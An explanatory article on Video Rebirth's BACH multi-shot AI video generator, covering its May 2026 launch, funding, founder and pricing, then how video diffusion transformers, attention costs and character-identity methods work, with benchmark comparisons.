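# BACH, Video Rebirth's multi-shot AI video generator

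## The launch, the company and the basic terms

BACH is an AI system that makes short films. Video Rebirth, a start-up based in Singapore, opened it to the public on 7 May 2026. A user uploads pictures of the people and places to include, describes what should happen in each shot, and gets a video of up to 30 seconds with several shots and a soundtrack. Most other generators still aimed at a single moment, such as one camera movement or one view of a product, as the rival company PixVerse noted in *BACH AI Video Generator*, a blog post about the launch. Anyone who wanted a scene from several angles had to assemble it from separate clips.

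Much of the public information about BACH comes from the company's own announcement (Video Rebirth, 2026), which describes a multi-shot feature called Montage. The user supplies photographs of the characters and pictures of the locations, then describes the sequence of shots. The user can direct a character to show a different emotion in each shot, such as calm, then anger, then quiet tears. Montage handles the transitions automatically. The video is 1080p, or standard high definition (1,920 by 1,080 pixels), and the company stresses that BACH generates it at that size rather than enlarging a smaller picture. Sound effects, voice-over and background music are generated in the same process.

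The 30-second figure applies to Montage, and ordinary requests seem to have had a much lower limit. In its launch-week round-up, *5 New Video AI Tools Dropping This Week*, the software company MindStudio gave a maximum of six seconds at 720p or 1080p and listed the montage feature separately. Karmi (2026), *شركة فيديو سنغافورية ناشئة أسسها رئيس الذكاء الاصطناعي السابق في Tencent*, an Arabic translation of a June 2026 Forbes article, gives a longer figure, 45 seconds. Video Rebirth may have raised the limit in the weeks after the launch, or the number may be a mistake. The company's own figure is safer for the 7 May version.

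Before the launch, a preview version of BACH entered in sixth place on the public ranking of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The company put that result in the subtitle of its announcement.

### Shots, cuts and clips

A multi-shot film is a video with several shots that share characters, places and a story. A shot is uninterrupted footage from one camera, and a cut is the point where the picture switches from one shot to the next. For example, a 30-second advertisement for a café might show a woman in a yellow raincoat coming in from the street, filmed from the back of the room, then her hands around a cup, and then her face as she recognises someone at the door. That advertisement has three shots and two cuts.

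"Clip" is more a software term than a film term. It means whatever a model returns from one request, and with most generators it contains a single shot.

A reference image is a picture that the user gives the model to show how a person, product or place should look. A written description such as "a woman of about thirty in a yellow raincoat" fits many different women and raincoats, so a model given only those words may generate a different woman and raincoat each time. Photographs of a specific actress and café leave much less room for variation.

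With a generator that makes one shot per request, the café advertisement takes at least three requests. Nothing carries over from one request to the next unless the user feeds it back in, so the woman's raincoat may have a hood when she enters and none when the camera reaches her face, or the rain outside the window may have stopped. The user tries again until the clips match. Someone then has to trim the clips, since the usable part of each may last only two seconds, pick the exact frame for each cut, and match the colours of the shots. They also have to lay one continuous track of rain and café noise under the joins, because sound that comes with separate clips stops and restarts at every cut.

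Creators can use shortcuts such as clip chaining, which typically uses the last frame of one clip as the starting image for the next, and scene extension, in which the model continues a clip it has already made. Video Rebirth argued in its announcement that people using either method must still generate the segments separately, keep them consistent by hand and assemble them in other software. It claimed that Montage "replaces this entire pipeline" and takes an advertising campaign from concept to finished film in minutes.

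The labour the company wants to remove is real. Dean (2026) reported in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* that the director Kévin Mendiboure needed 3,229 generations and 242 hours to make his short film *Catacombs*, or about one generation every four and a half minutes. Mismatched clips cannot account for all of that work, because directors also discard takes when the acting is flat or the idea was wrong, as they do on a real set.

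Cassandra Brooksbank, who directs commercials, used a tool with more built-in help. In 2021 she pitched an advertisement for AXE, a comedy in which a man's puffer jacket inflates on an underground train, but the idea was dropped for lack of budget. Five years later she made a 60-second version on Absurd, an AI film-making platform that keeps a persistent memory of each project. According to gen-ai.news' *My AXE Commercial Died in a Budget Meeting* (2026), she still wrote a treatment, cast the characters, scouted locations and drew storyboards, much as she would for a live shoot, and finished by editing it in Premiere, a standard editing program.

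That last step suggests a limit to Video Rebirth's claim. Directors use editing to set the timing of a joke, for example, as well as to repair the joins between clips. A system that generates a film with the cuts already in place removes the need to join clips, but a director who wants the second shot to end half a second sooner will probably still use an editing program.

### Wei Liu and the choice of video

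Wei Liu, Video Rebirth's co-founder and chief executive, took his doctorate at Columbia University and worked as a researcher at IBM before he joined Tencent, the Chinese internet company. There he directed computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video, at the company's AI laboratory. He became best known for Hunyuan, Tencent's foundation model. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that a company trains once and then adapts to many uses.)

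Accounts of his position vary slightly. He was a co-founder of Hunyuan and its chief AI scientist. Bloomberg Law's *Tencent AI Veteran Raises Funds for Rival to OpenAI Sora* (2025) reports that he oversaw the model's development, and Vincent Chow of the South China Morning Post, in an article PulseAugur indexed under *Ex-Tencent AI lead*, called him the head of the Hunyuan team. All of these accounts place him near the top of one of China's largest AI programmes. His background is therefore in building models, and the film vocabulary in BACH's marketing came later.

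According to Bloomberg Law, Liu founded Video Rebirth in October 2024. A year later, Bloomberg Law described the company as a future rival to Sora, OpenAI's video generator. By May 2026 OpenAI had dropped its Sora app, and Liu was citing that decision as a sign that American companies had left an opening.

He made this case in an interview with the South China Morning Post. The Korean news site Digital Today retold the interview but misprinted the company's name as "Video Reverse". Liu thinks Chinese makers of large language models copy the core technology of American companies or of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. He thinks their models score close to American ones on benchmarks but are less useful in practice, and that the companies are slower to innovate. He estimated that China was at least three months behind the United States and thought the gap could reach six months before the end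 of 2026.

He thought video was different. Two Chinese models, ByteDance's Seedance and Kuaishou's Kling, already stood near the top of the international rankings, while American companies had turned most of their attention to language models. Video models also need fewer parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) than the largest language models, so a developer can build one with less computing power. That matters to Chinese companies because American export controls limit their access to the most advanced chips.

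Liu was raising money when he said this, and the argument is also a pitch to investors. It doesn't fully account for cost. Karmi estimates that training a leading video model can cost as much as tens of millions of dollars, and that running one for customers costs far more. A smaller model can still be expensive to run if every request produces hundreds of frames.

Digital Today treats Video Rebirth as part of China's AI industry, although its headquarters are in Singapore. Liu and his co-founders placed key research and development staff in Hong Kong. The city's science park, HKSTP, lists the company in its directory under *Video Rebirth Limited* and describes it as a start-up that aims to lead the industry in video generation.

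### Eighty million dollars and a late product

Video Rebirth announced its first large investment, a $50 million seed round, on 5 November 2025. The investors included Qiming Venture Partners, a Shanghai venture-capital firm, and Actoz Soft, a South Korean video game maker. In a statement carried in TechNode Global's *AI Video Startup Video Rebirth Raises $50 Million in Funding*, the company already called its model series "Bach" and promised a 1.0 product for December. Liu also described the larger plan in that statement, which is to use video generation as a path to world models, systems that predict how a scene will change.

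Bach did not launch publicly in December as promised. On 18 March 2026, Video Rebirth (2026) announced in *Video Rebirth Secures $80 Million to Build the World's First Industrial-Grade AI Engine* that it had closed its funding round and that the money would fund Bach's launch, which was still to come. The public got access on 7 May, five months later than promised. The launch announcement doesn't mention the earlier date or explain the delay. It also gives no date for the preview version, except that it came before the launch.

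The $80 million in funding that Video Rebirth announced in March includes the $50 million it announced in November. The other $30 million was an extension, as Pulse 2.0 explained in *Video Rebirth*, and the company planned to spend it mainly on scaling up and selling the Bach models. The valuation was not disclosed.

Karmi names six investors in the full round. Besides Qiming and Actoz Soft, they are:

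- AMD Ventures, the investment arm of the American chip designer AMD
- ZER01NE, the investment arm of the Hyundai Motor Group
- Hiven, an investment company with ties to CJ Group, a South Korean food and entertainment business
- Gaw Capital, a private investment firm in Hong Kong

Some of these backers work in the industries that Video Rebirth is targeting with BACH, which are advertising, entertainment, film and games. Actoz Soft makes games, and CJ Group has an entertainment business. But an investment manager at Hyundai Cradle, a programme within ZER01NE, told Forbes that video generation was much more than a way to make content, and pointed to later uses in "physical AI", which usually means AI for machines such as robots and vehicles.

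Video Rebirth is tiny for its field, with about 30 employees across Singapore and Hong Kong in June 2026. If a leading video model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, $80 million pays for a few attempts at most, before salaries and the computers that serve customers. Forbes similarly wrote that, on paper, the company should be out of the race. Liu told the magazine that the preview's high ranking was a strong sign that the company's technical approach worked.

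### Customers, credits and the months since the launch

Before the public launch, Video Rebirth had started trials with business customers. Its list covered game developers, advertising agencies, workshops that make short dramas, studios that work in film and television, and one big online shopping platform that operates internationally, but it named none of them. It wrote that each was "evaluating" how BACH would fit into its existing production. This suggests interest from several industries, but it doesn't establish that any of these companies had bought BACH or released a film made with it. The announcement contains no results from the trials.

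Individual users pay with prepaid credits, which they use up by generating video. New users received some free credits on signing up. MindStudio reported that a subscription in launch week cost $12 a month for 800 credits, or 1.5 cents per credit. Customers normally lose unused credits at a monthly reset, but Video Rebirth promised people who subscribed in May that their credits would never expire, even if they later cancelled. That offer is more useful to people who make films in bursts, such as an agency with gaps between campaigns, than to people who generate video every day and use all their credits each month.

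For larger customers, the company offered an enterprise API, which lets a client's own software send requests to BACH and collect the finished video. A studio could use it to connect BACH to the systems that store its scripts and footage. Video Rebirth also advertised custom production environments that safeguard intellectual property. That would matter to a studio before it uploaded pictures of an unreleased character, but the announcement does not describe how the safeguard works.

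PixVerse listed pricing, API details, reliability and rights among the points still unclear after the launch. PixVerse competes with Video Rebirth and had a motive to look for gaps, but its list is fair. An agency that wants to put a generated advertisement on television needs to know who owns it and how often requests fail, and the launch announcement settles neither question. Months later, in October 2026, the software directory Toolradar still directed readers of its page *Video Rebirth* to the company's sales staff for business prices.

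Video Rebirth told Forbes in June that it was raising a new funding round in July, but declined to give details. Digital Today reported that the company was also developing BACH 2.0 and Olympus, a model for simulating the real world. On 22 July the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced) published *行业纷纷涌向世界模型之际，Video Rebirth选择了「视频原生」这条路* (2026), an article on the company's "video-native" route to world models. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the July round closed or whether Video Rebirth has released BACH 2.0 or any other new version of BACH since June.

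## How a diffusion transformer makes video, and what is known of BACH's design

Video Rebirth calls BACH's architecture a Dual Diffusion Transformer. The company has not explained "dual", but several other developers have described their diffusion transformers in detail. A diffusion transformer is a neural network that makes a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, it relates all parts of the video to one another.

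*HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), by the Tencent Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, gives one of the fuller descriptions of a video diffusion transformer, an open model with 8.3 billion parameters. Wei Liu used to work at Tencent, but the team published the report a year after he founded Video Rebirth, so it explains how such systems work in general and offers little evidence about BACH's design.

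### From frames to tokens

Each pixel in a video frame needs three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A 1080p frame therefore takes about 6.2 million numbers, and 30 seconds of video at 30 frames a second takes 5.6 billion. Most of these are nearly redundant. For example, the café wall behind the woman in the yellow raincoat barely changes from one frame to the next.

Developers exploit this with a network called an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the video into a much smaller block of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into frames. In HunyuanVideo 1.5, each position in the latent holds 32 numbers and covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels over 4 frames. The original patch has 3,072 colour values, so the latent is 96 times smaller than the video.

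The transformer then processes the latent as tokens, small blocks each marked with its place in the picture and in time. A token may cover a single latent position or a few neighbouring ones. A language model helps turn the user's written request into tokens too. HunyuanVideo 1.5 uses Qwen2.5-VL for this, which handles both text and images, and adds a separate encoder for any lettering that should appear in the picture, such as the café's name on the window.

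### Learning to remove noise

At the start of generation, the latent contains only random numbers. The network learns to turn them into video by training on real videos that developers have partly obscured with noise. Many recent systems, including HunyuanVideo, use a training method called flow matching. The SkyReels team at Skywork AI gives the training objective in *SkyReels-V4* (2026), which describes a model that generates video and sound together.

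Let x be the latent of a real video, ε a block of random noise of the same size, and t a random number between 0 and 1. The developers mix the two:

z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

When t is 0, z is pure noise, and when t is 1, it is the clean video. At 0.3 it is 30% video and 70% noise. As t rises, z moves in a straight line from the noise to the video, and the direction of that line is x − ε. The network receives z, t and a caption c, and has to predict the direction. If v(z, t, c) is its prediction, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

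L = E ‖v(z, t, c) − (x − ε)‖²

The formula gives the squared gap between the predicted direction and the true one, averaged over many videos, noise samples and values of t (E stands for this average). SkyReels-V4 adds a second term of the same form for sound.

To generate a new video, the system starts from noise at t = 0 and follows the network's predictions. With 50 equal steps, each step moves the latent one-fiftieth of the way:

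new z = z + (1/50)·v(z, t, c)

A single large step would not work well. Thousands of different videos fit the words "a woman in a yellow raincoat enters a café", and a network trained to minimize squared error does best at first by predicting their average, which would decode to a blur. After a small step, the latent is closer to some of those videos than to others, so the next prediction can be more specific. Layout and broad movement tend to settle early, and texture settles late.

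Many systems also strengthen the influence of the text. At each step they compute one prediction with the caption and one without it, then use the difference to push the latent further toward the caption. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, doubles the computation, so developers often train a later version of the model to produce the strengthened prediction in a single pass. After the last step, the decoder turns the clean latent into frames.

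### Attention and the price of a longer film

The sleeve of the raincoat should look the same in the eighth second as in the first, so the tokens that represent it at those two moments have to influence each other. Attention does this. From each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token in the video, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and gives the token a weighted average of all the values. In symbols:

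Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of one query, and softmax turns scores into weights. A sleeve token might give large weights to other sleeve tokens and almost none to the ceiling. Attention can also include reference images. SkyReels-V4 encodes them as latents and places them before the video's first frame, at negative time positions, so that every video token can draw on them.

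With n tokens there are n × n comparisons between queries and keys. Twice as many tokens therefore cost four times as much attention.

The table below works this out for 1080p video. It assumes 30 frames a second, the compression of HunyuanVideo 1.5, one token for each latent position, and attention across the whole video at once. Each latent frame has 120 × 67.5 positions, or 8,100. (A real system would pad the picture slightly to avoid the half.)

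| | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video frames | 300 | 900 |
| Latent frames | 75 | 225 |
| Latent positions | 607,500 | 1,822,500 |
| Comparisons in one attention operation | 0.37 trillion | 3.3 trillion |

The longer video has three times as many positions, so attention takes nine times as much computation. The network computes attention in each layer at each denoising step.

Video Rebirth has not disclosed how much BACH compresses video, so BACH's numbers may be very different. If each latent position covered 32 by 32 pixels, the number of positions would fall to a quarter and the attention computation to a sixteenth. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *REDUCIO*, argue that video has far more redundancy than still images and can therefore be compressed much more.

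Total running time grows more slowly than the square of the number of tokens, because attention is only part of the work. The rest of the network handles each token separately, so its running time rises in proportion to the number of tokens. The Tencent team timed HunyuanVideo 1.5 on eight Nvidia H800 chips. At 720p, one denoising step took 2.0 seconds for a clip of 121 frames and 5.5 seconds for 241 frames, or 2.7 times as long for twice the length. At 480p, where there are fewer tokens, the same doubling made a step only 1.9 times as long. Attention takes a growing share of the time as video length and resolution increase, and the 30-second film in the table has about eight times as many positions as the largest clip in those tests.

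### How published systems cut the cost

Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons. HunyuanVideo 1.5 divides the latent into blocks and scores each pair by how closely the two match, with a penalty for blocks that largely duplicate others. It combines the best-scoring pairs with a rule about which blocks are near each other, and computes attention only for the pairs that remain. This cut the 5.5-second step to 2.9 seconds. The version in *SkyReels-V4* first compares rough averages of small cubes of video, then applies full attention inside the cubes that look relevant, which takes about a third of the usual attention computation. Sparse attention can skip a comparison that matters, such as one between two views of a face that leaves the picture and comes back.

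*ReHyAt* (Ghafoorian and Habibian) combines ordinary attention with linear attention, which requires less computation. The model processes the video in chunks and carries forward a fixed-size summary, so its memory use stays constant regardless of the video's length.

Developers can also reduce the number of denoising steps. *Magic 1-For-1* (2025), a paper on fast video generation, describes one method, progressive distillation, which Salimans and Ho introduced in 2022. A "student" network learns to do in one step what its "teacher" does in two. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, so each round halves the number of steps. NVIDIA used a different form of distillation for a preview of SANA-Video 2.0 that makes about five seconds of 720p video in four steps, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *SANA-Video 2.0 4-Step Preview* (2026).

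Distillation can greatly reduce generation time. *SURF* (Ding, 2026) puts the time for five seconds of 720p video at roughly 50 minutes with leading models and 6 minutes with a distilled one. These times depend heavily on the model and the hardware. With eight chips and several other shortcuts, the Tencent team generated ten seconds of 720p video in 97 seconds, or 58 with sparse attention, while still using all 50 steps.

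The remaining common method is to generate video at low resolution and enlarge it. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so full attention at 1080p takes about five times as much computation. HunyuanVideo 1.5 avoids most of that computation by generating at 480p to 720p, then using a second network to reach 1080p in a few steps. SkyReels-V4 generates the whole clip at low resolution and a few keyframes at high resolution. A second network uses the keyframes to sharpen the rest of the clip and adds frames between the existing ones. The main model trains on video at 16 frames a second, while the finished clips run at up to 32.

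### Native 1080p and 30 frames a second

Video Rebirth describes BACH's 1080p output as "not interpolated, not upscaled". If this is accurate, the transformer generates the full grid of latent positions for a 1080p frame, and either computes full attention over that grid or reduces the computation in some other way.

"Interpolated" could refer to pixels or to frames. The launch announcement gives no frame rate, but *BACH 1.0*, on the software directory AIStart, lists 30 frames a second with no interpolation or upscaling. Toolradar, another directory, also lists native 30 frames a second. Both are probably repeating the company's marketing. If the frame rate is native, the transformer generates every frame itself, without a second network adding frames to a slower video.

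The 1080p claim is plausible. In *Transform Trained Transformer for Accelerating Native 4K Video Generation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues adapt existing models to generate frames with about four times as many pixels as 1080p. They still call native 4K a critical challenge because the computation needed for full attention grows so quickly. Native 1080p is easier, although 30 seconds of it is a lot of video to process at once.

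A claim of native resolution is also hard to check from the outside, because a file from an upscaling system has the same number of pixels as a file from a native one. The term "native" is imprecise, too. *LUVE* (2026) presents a system that enlarges the latent before the decoder turns it into frames, and HunyuanVideo 1.5 also upscales in the latent. A company with such a system could say, with some justification, that it never enlarged a finished picture.

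Researchers at Video Rebirth appear to have worked on this technique. Wei Liu and his colleague Mengyang Liu are among the six authors of Wu, Po and colleagues (2026), *Through the PRISM*, a paper on judging the quality of unfinished videos. It cites another 2026 paper, *A lightweight latent upscaling framework for scalable video generation*, whose six authors have the same surnames and initials as those of *Through the PRISM*. BACH may not use upscaling, since companies publish plenty of research that never reaches their products, but the connection is a reason to ask Video Rebirth what it counts as upscaling.

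Most viewers may see little difference between video generated at high resolution and video generated at low resolution and then upscaled. Qiu (2026) compared the two approaches in *HiStream*. The native high-resolution system scored 85.00 for quality, against 84.71 with upscaling, and 80.97 for how well the video matched the request, against 81.04. Qiu favors native generation more for its fine texture, which upscalers often miss or invent. That matters if an advertisement depends on showing the fabric of a coat or the print on a label.

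### Directing the camera and the light

Video Rebirth credits the Dual Diffusion Transformer with following a film-maker's instructions. Its announcement gives three examples:

- In a whip pan, the camera swings round so fast that the picture smears. The company says BACH's blur and change of speed match those of a real camera.
- In a rack focus, the focus moves from one subject to another during the shot, perhaps from the cup in the woman's hands to the man at the door. The company claims the accuracy of a real lens.
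- Rembrandt lighting puts one lamp high and to the side, which leaves a small triangle of light on the darker cheek. The company says this triangle comes from "physically modelled interaction" and that BACH does not add it afterwards as a filter.

The company also says BACH can work in many visual styles, including photorealism, film noir, anime, stop-motion and pop art, and keep characters consistent in all of them.

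Published systems learn this vocabulary largely from captions. The Tencent team trained a captioning model to label each video with its type of shot, angle, composition, lighting, colours and style. It trained another model to recognise camera movements, and added that model's high-confidence predictions to the captions so that users could later ask for those movements by name. If thousands of training videos have "whip pan" in their captions, the network learns what usually happens to the picture when those words appear. The SkyReels team used captions with a fixed structure in the final stages of training, and uses a separate tool to rewrite users' requests in the same form. Much of a model's apparent understanding of film direction may come from this preparation. Video Rebirth has said little about how it prepares its data.

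The phrase "physically modelled" needs care for the same reason. A standard diffusion transformer has no explicit model of a lamp, a lens or a three-dimensional face. It learns from training footage how faces tend to look under this kind of light, and it uses those patterns to predict a new one, often very accurately. If BACH contains an explicit model of light, the announcement doesn't describe it.

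Outsiders could test BACH's videos without knowing its design. Film cameras commonly keep the shutter open for half of the time between frames, so the blur in a whip pan should be about half as long as the distance the background moves between frames. When an actor under Rembrandt lighting turns her head, the triangle of light on her cheek should change shape and then disappear, rather than move with the cheek as if painted on. The announcement contains no such measurements.

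Video Rebirth's account of what each component does has also changed. When the company raised its first $50 million, Pulse 2.0 described better light and shadow as a benefit of Physics-Native Attention, which Video Rebirth now credits with keeping characters stable. By the launch six months later, the company credited the Dual Diffusion Transformer with lighting. The design may have changed in that time, or the marketing team may have described the same design differently.

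### What "dual" could mean

The word has several meanings in published designs, and two of them appear in *SkyReels-V4*. In that model's early layers, text tokens and video tokens pass through separate sets of weights, because words and pictures need different processing, but attention lets each draw on the other. In the later layers they share one set of weights, which is more efficient. The SkyReels team found that the model learned faster with this mixture than with either arrangement throughout.

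The SkyReels team also calls the whole model "dual-stream". It has one branch for video and a matching branch for sound, and the two exchange information at every layer so that, for example, the noise of a door can coincide with its movement on screen. The team started the video branch from an existing text-to-video model and trained the sound branch from scratch.

Other researchers split the work in other ways. *LUVE* uses "dual frequency experts", one for the picture's coarse structure and one for its fine detail. In robotics, one diffusion transformer may generate video while another generates the robot's movements.

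Separate streams for text and video would fit Video Rebirth's claims best, since the company presents the architecture as a way to follow written directions. That design would also be the least distinctive, because Tencent's publicly released HunyuanVideo 1.5 has 54 dual-stream blocks. Separate branches for video and sound would fit BACH's built-in soundtrack, but they wouldn't explain better camera moves, such as whip pans.

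PonPon, another software vendor, gives a more specific account in an article also titled *BACH 1.0*, which describes two parallel streams, one of them for spatial fidelity. Nothing in the launch announcement supports this. Video Rebirth has not disclosed which meaning it intends, and its design may match none of these.

The ranking that Liu took as a sign of the design's success shows that people liked the videos, but it can't separate the architecture's effect from that of the training data, captions, model size or computing power. Any of these could account for a good result.

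### Multi-Step Sampling Loss and the company's research

PixVerse also found the technical name Multi-Step Sampling Loss on Video Rebirth's website. A loss is a quantity that training is meant to reduce, such as L in the flow-matching formula, and sampling is generating a video step by step. The name suggests that the model is trained on several denoising steps together.

A loss that covers a run of steps could serve at least two purposes. It could teach the network to correct its own mistakes. Ordinary flow matching trains the network at one random value of t, always on a mixture that contains a real video. During generation, however, the network continues from its own previous result, so a small mistake in the third step carries into the fourth. The loss could also be a kind of distillation, meant to make the same video in fewer steps.

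Video Rebirth has not said what the loss does. Correcting mistakes would mainly improve the picture, while distillation would mainly make BACH faster and cheaper to run. Karmi reports that BACH had the lowest price per minute of video among the top ten models. That would be consistent with distillation, but a new company may also charge less than its costs to win business.

*Through the PRISM* shows more clearly what the company's researchers were working on in mid-2026. Most tools that score AI-generated video need finished frames, so a developer who wants the best of ten versions of a shot must finish generating all ten. Wu and colleagues took the early layers of an existing video diffusion transformer, left them unchanged, and trained a small add-on to predict, from the noisy latent, which of two videos people would prefer.

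The largest version of the new method agreed with human choices about 73% of the time on one benchmark, excluding ties, when the videos were still very noisy. The best conventional scorer agreed 52% of the time, close to chance. On finished videos, a conventional scorer did better, with 77% agreement to the new method's 74%. A developer can therefore use the new method to drop weak candidates after a few steps, which made generating and choosing among several videos up to ten times more efficient.

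A service like BACH could use this to make several attempts at each request and show the customer only the best. But the experiments used the open models Wan2.1 and CogVideoX, and the paper appeared a month after BACH's launch. The paper suggests, as future work, that its scores could also guide training at individual denoising steps, which sounds close to a multi-step sampling loss.

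## Physics-Native Attention, stable characters and the world-model aim

Video Rebirth attributes BACH's stable characters to a mechanism it calls Physics-Native Attention (PNA). The company says PNA builds a character's identity "from the physics up", starting with bone structure, skin tone, proportions and the muscle movements that produce expressions. It calls the result "locked identity", and argued at the launch that most rivals aim only for visual similarity from shot to shot.

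A system that can separate a person's identity from her expression can keep the woman in the café advertisement looking like the same person as she goes from calm to anger to tears. Video Rebirth says BACH follows directions for facial expressions down to "the micro-expression level", including the intensity of an angry gaze and the tension in a brow. Psychologists use "micro-expression" for an involuntary expression that lasts a fraction of a second, but the company seems to mean fine detail in ordinary expressions.

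Video Rebirth has published very little that would let an engineer judge this. It has not disclosed PNA's inputs, which could be video tokens alone or could include a three-dimensional model of the face. It also has not described the training signal that rewards the network for getting a cheekbone or a muscle right. It gives no error rates, such as how often a face changes at a cut, and no ablation, a test in which developers remove one component and measure what gets worse.

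In the November 2025 statement carried by TechNode Global, the company credited its realism to PNA "combined with a curated data strategy". Better training videos alone could make a character's face steadier, so an ablation would be especially useful to separate the two effects.

The input also limits what any such mechanism can do. BACH's users upload photographs, and a few photographs from different angles show skin tone and much of the shape of a face, but much less about how the person's facial muscles move. *AnyID* (Wang, Sheng et al., 2026) defines identity in nearly the same terms as Video Rebirth, as three-dimensional facial structure plus a characteristic way of changing expression, and argues that a single picture cannot capture both. Given one photograph of a calm woman, a generator has to base the way she cries on what it learned from other people. That hardly matters for an invented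 character, but it matters for a famous actress whose audience has seen her cry in many films.

### How published systems keep a person the same

An early way to keep a character consistent was to fine-tune the generator, training the finished model a little longer on pictures of that character. This can work well, but the developer has to repeat it for every new character. Video Rebirth promises a finished campaign film within minutes of the user uploading the pictures, so BACH probably uses a different method.

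Newer systems train once on many people and then accept a reference image as input. *Lynx* (2026) uses the image in two ways. A face-recognition network called ArcFace turns it into a list of numbers, which a small add-on converts into a few identity tokens. A second add-on feeds detailed features of the image into every layer of the transformer, where the video tokens can use them.

*Concat-ID* (2025) has a simpler design with no extra parameters. Like SkyReels-V4, it puts the encoded reference image in the same sequence as the video's latent and uses ordinary attention to combine them.

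A model can also get characters wrong when a film has several. In tests reported in *Rethinking Position Embedding as a Context Controller* (2026), a baseline model confused two people with similar faces or produced someone who matched neither reference. The paper's method uses the tokens' position codes to help keep the references apart.

*AnyID* starts from the same idea as *Concat-ID* and allows up to five references, which can be face pictures, wider portraits or video clips. The model encodes each one and places it beside the noisy video latent, marked as free of noise. References often conflict, such as when the woman has long hair in one and short hair in another, so the user chooses one as the primary reference. The prompt then describes only what should differ from it. For example, "She is wearing a yellow raincoat" changes her coat and leaves her hair as it was.

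Wang, Sheng and colleagues built this on Wan-5B, an open 5-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 300,000 clips sorted by person into 100,000 groups, taking the references and the target video from the same group. Annotators then compared pairs of generated videos. The team kept 1,000 pairs in which one video was clearly better in both likeness and following the prompt, and trained the model to prefer the better one. The whole process took about 4,500 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips.

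The test used 50 celebrities with five references each. *AnyID* scored 73.2% for facial similarity to all five references, and four rival systems scored between 68.9% and 70.0%. The rivals received only the primary reference because they accept only one. *AnyID* still scored 72.4% with the primary reference alone, so the extra references explain less than one point of its 3.2-point lead over the best rival. Twenty people also compared the videos directly and preferred *AnyID* for likeness in more than 70% of the pairings. The clips were five seconds long, so these results are weak evidence for how well it would keep a likeness in a 30-second film.

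### Why a stiff face can score well

Figures like these come from face recognition. A network such as ArcFace converts a face into a vector called an embedding. Its training pulls photographs of the same person together and pushes different people apart. The similarity of two faces a and b is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

s(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and unrelated faces usually score near 0. To score a video, a benchmark finds the face in each sampled frame, compares it with the references or with other frames, and averages the results. Researchers often rescale the cosine in different ways, so a score of 73% in one paper and 0.67 in another may not be comparable.

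Face recognition networks are trained to disregard expression, because they have to match a passport photograph with a laughing traveller. The identity score therefore contains almost no information about acting, and it can even favour bad acting. *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* (2026), a paper on swapping faces in video, cites results for a system called DreamID-V, whose similarity scores stayed high in frontal views with mild motion but fell considerably in profile views and intense action. Some of that drop is probably real distortion of the face, and some may come from the recogniser itself. Either way, a model gets a better average if its characters stare into the camera with the expressions from their photographs than if they turn away and shout.

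Copying from the reference can also make consistency scores misleadingly high. In the *AnyID* tests, the rival model SkyReels-A2 did best at keeping hair, clothing and background the same, scoring 78.1% on one measure against 68.8% for *AnyID*. This was partly because it pasted the reference's clothes and background into the new video regardless of the prompt. It scored only 50.2% for matching the requested appearance, against 86.6% for *AnyID*.

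The choice of face recogniser also matters because *Lynx* receives an ArcFace embedding as part of its input, so a test based on ArcFace would compare its output with an embedding it was given. A different recogniser gives a more independent check. *AnyID*, which doesn't use a face recogniser as input, also led on CurricularFace, scoring 67.5% against at most 65.1% for the others.

Acting needs a separate measure, because a face with a frozen expression would still pass the identity test. The Facial Action Coding System breaks expressions down into numbered muscle movements called action units (lowering the brow is number 4), and software can estimate their strength in each frame. To test BACH's claim, an outsider could generate the calm, angry and tearful shots and compute both measures. The embedding should barely change from shot to shot, while the action units should change as the director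 asked.

### Emotion across a cut

*PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark close to this. It takes 1,000 sequences from existing video, averaging 5.3 shots each, and has generators produce their own versions. A small vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, scores the emotions using the video, the prompt and the action units. The paper does not test BACH.

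The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for four of the nine systems that received a separate description of each shot. "Emotional arc" means feelings develop coherently over the whole sequence.

| System | Visual fidelity | Identity | Natural expression | Emotional arc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance | 0.981 | 0.673 | 0.907 | 0.617 |
| HoloCine | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.792 | 0.343 |
| LTX-2.3 | 0.892 | 0.572 | 0.758 | 0.403 |
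| ShotStream | 0.994 | 0.548 | 0.677 | 0.367 |

The nine systems average 0.75 for natural expression and 0.42 for emotional arc. Individual faces usually look believable, but the feelings often don't follow from one shot to the next. The benchmark calibrates each measure separately, so the size of that gap is approximate, and comparing systems on a single measure is safer. Seedance, ByteDance's commercial model, has a large lead in emotional arc, and the next-best system, STAGE, scores 0.443. ShotStream has the highest visual fidelity but one of the weaker emotional arcs, so visual fidelity is a poor guide to the acting.

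The automatic judge is imperfect. Ten experts rated 25 of the generated sequences, and the judge's choice of the better of two sequences matched theirs 70% of the time for emotion and 65% for the movement of the face from moment to moment. Guessing would match 50% of the time, so a difference of a few hundredths between two systems' scores may not be meaningful.

*Rethinking Position Embedding as a Context Controller* includes a comparison with two commercial systems that also work from reference images. In those systems' videos, each shot usually looked plausible, but the lighting, scene layout and small character features often changed at the cuts. Video Rebirth is therefore trying to solve a real problem that strong competitors still had in 2026. The company's examples illustrate what it wants BACH to do, but measuring how often it succeeds would require an independent test on many sequences.

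A studio that needs an exact performance could instead film a real actor and use the method in *ID-V2V* (2026), which changes the look of the video but keeps the performance. One set of signals, including maps of the face's surface, preserves the likeness, expression and gaze. Another set, including an edited frame and the depth of the scene, controls the new appearance. BACH's customers are presumably hoping to avoid filming anyone. But an actor can show exactly how angry the woman should be, while a written request for "anger sparked by confrontation" leaves most of that to the model.

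### Adding physics to a video generator

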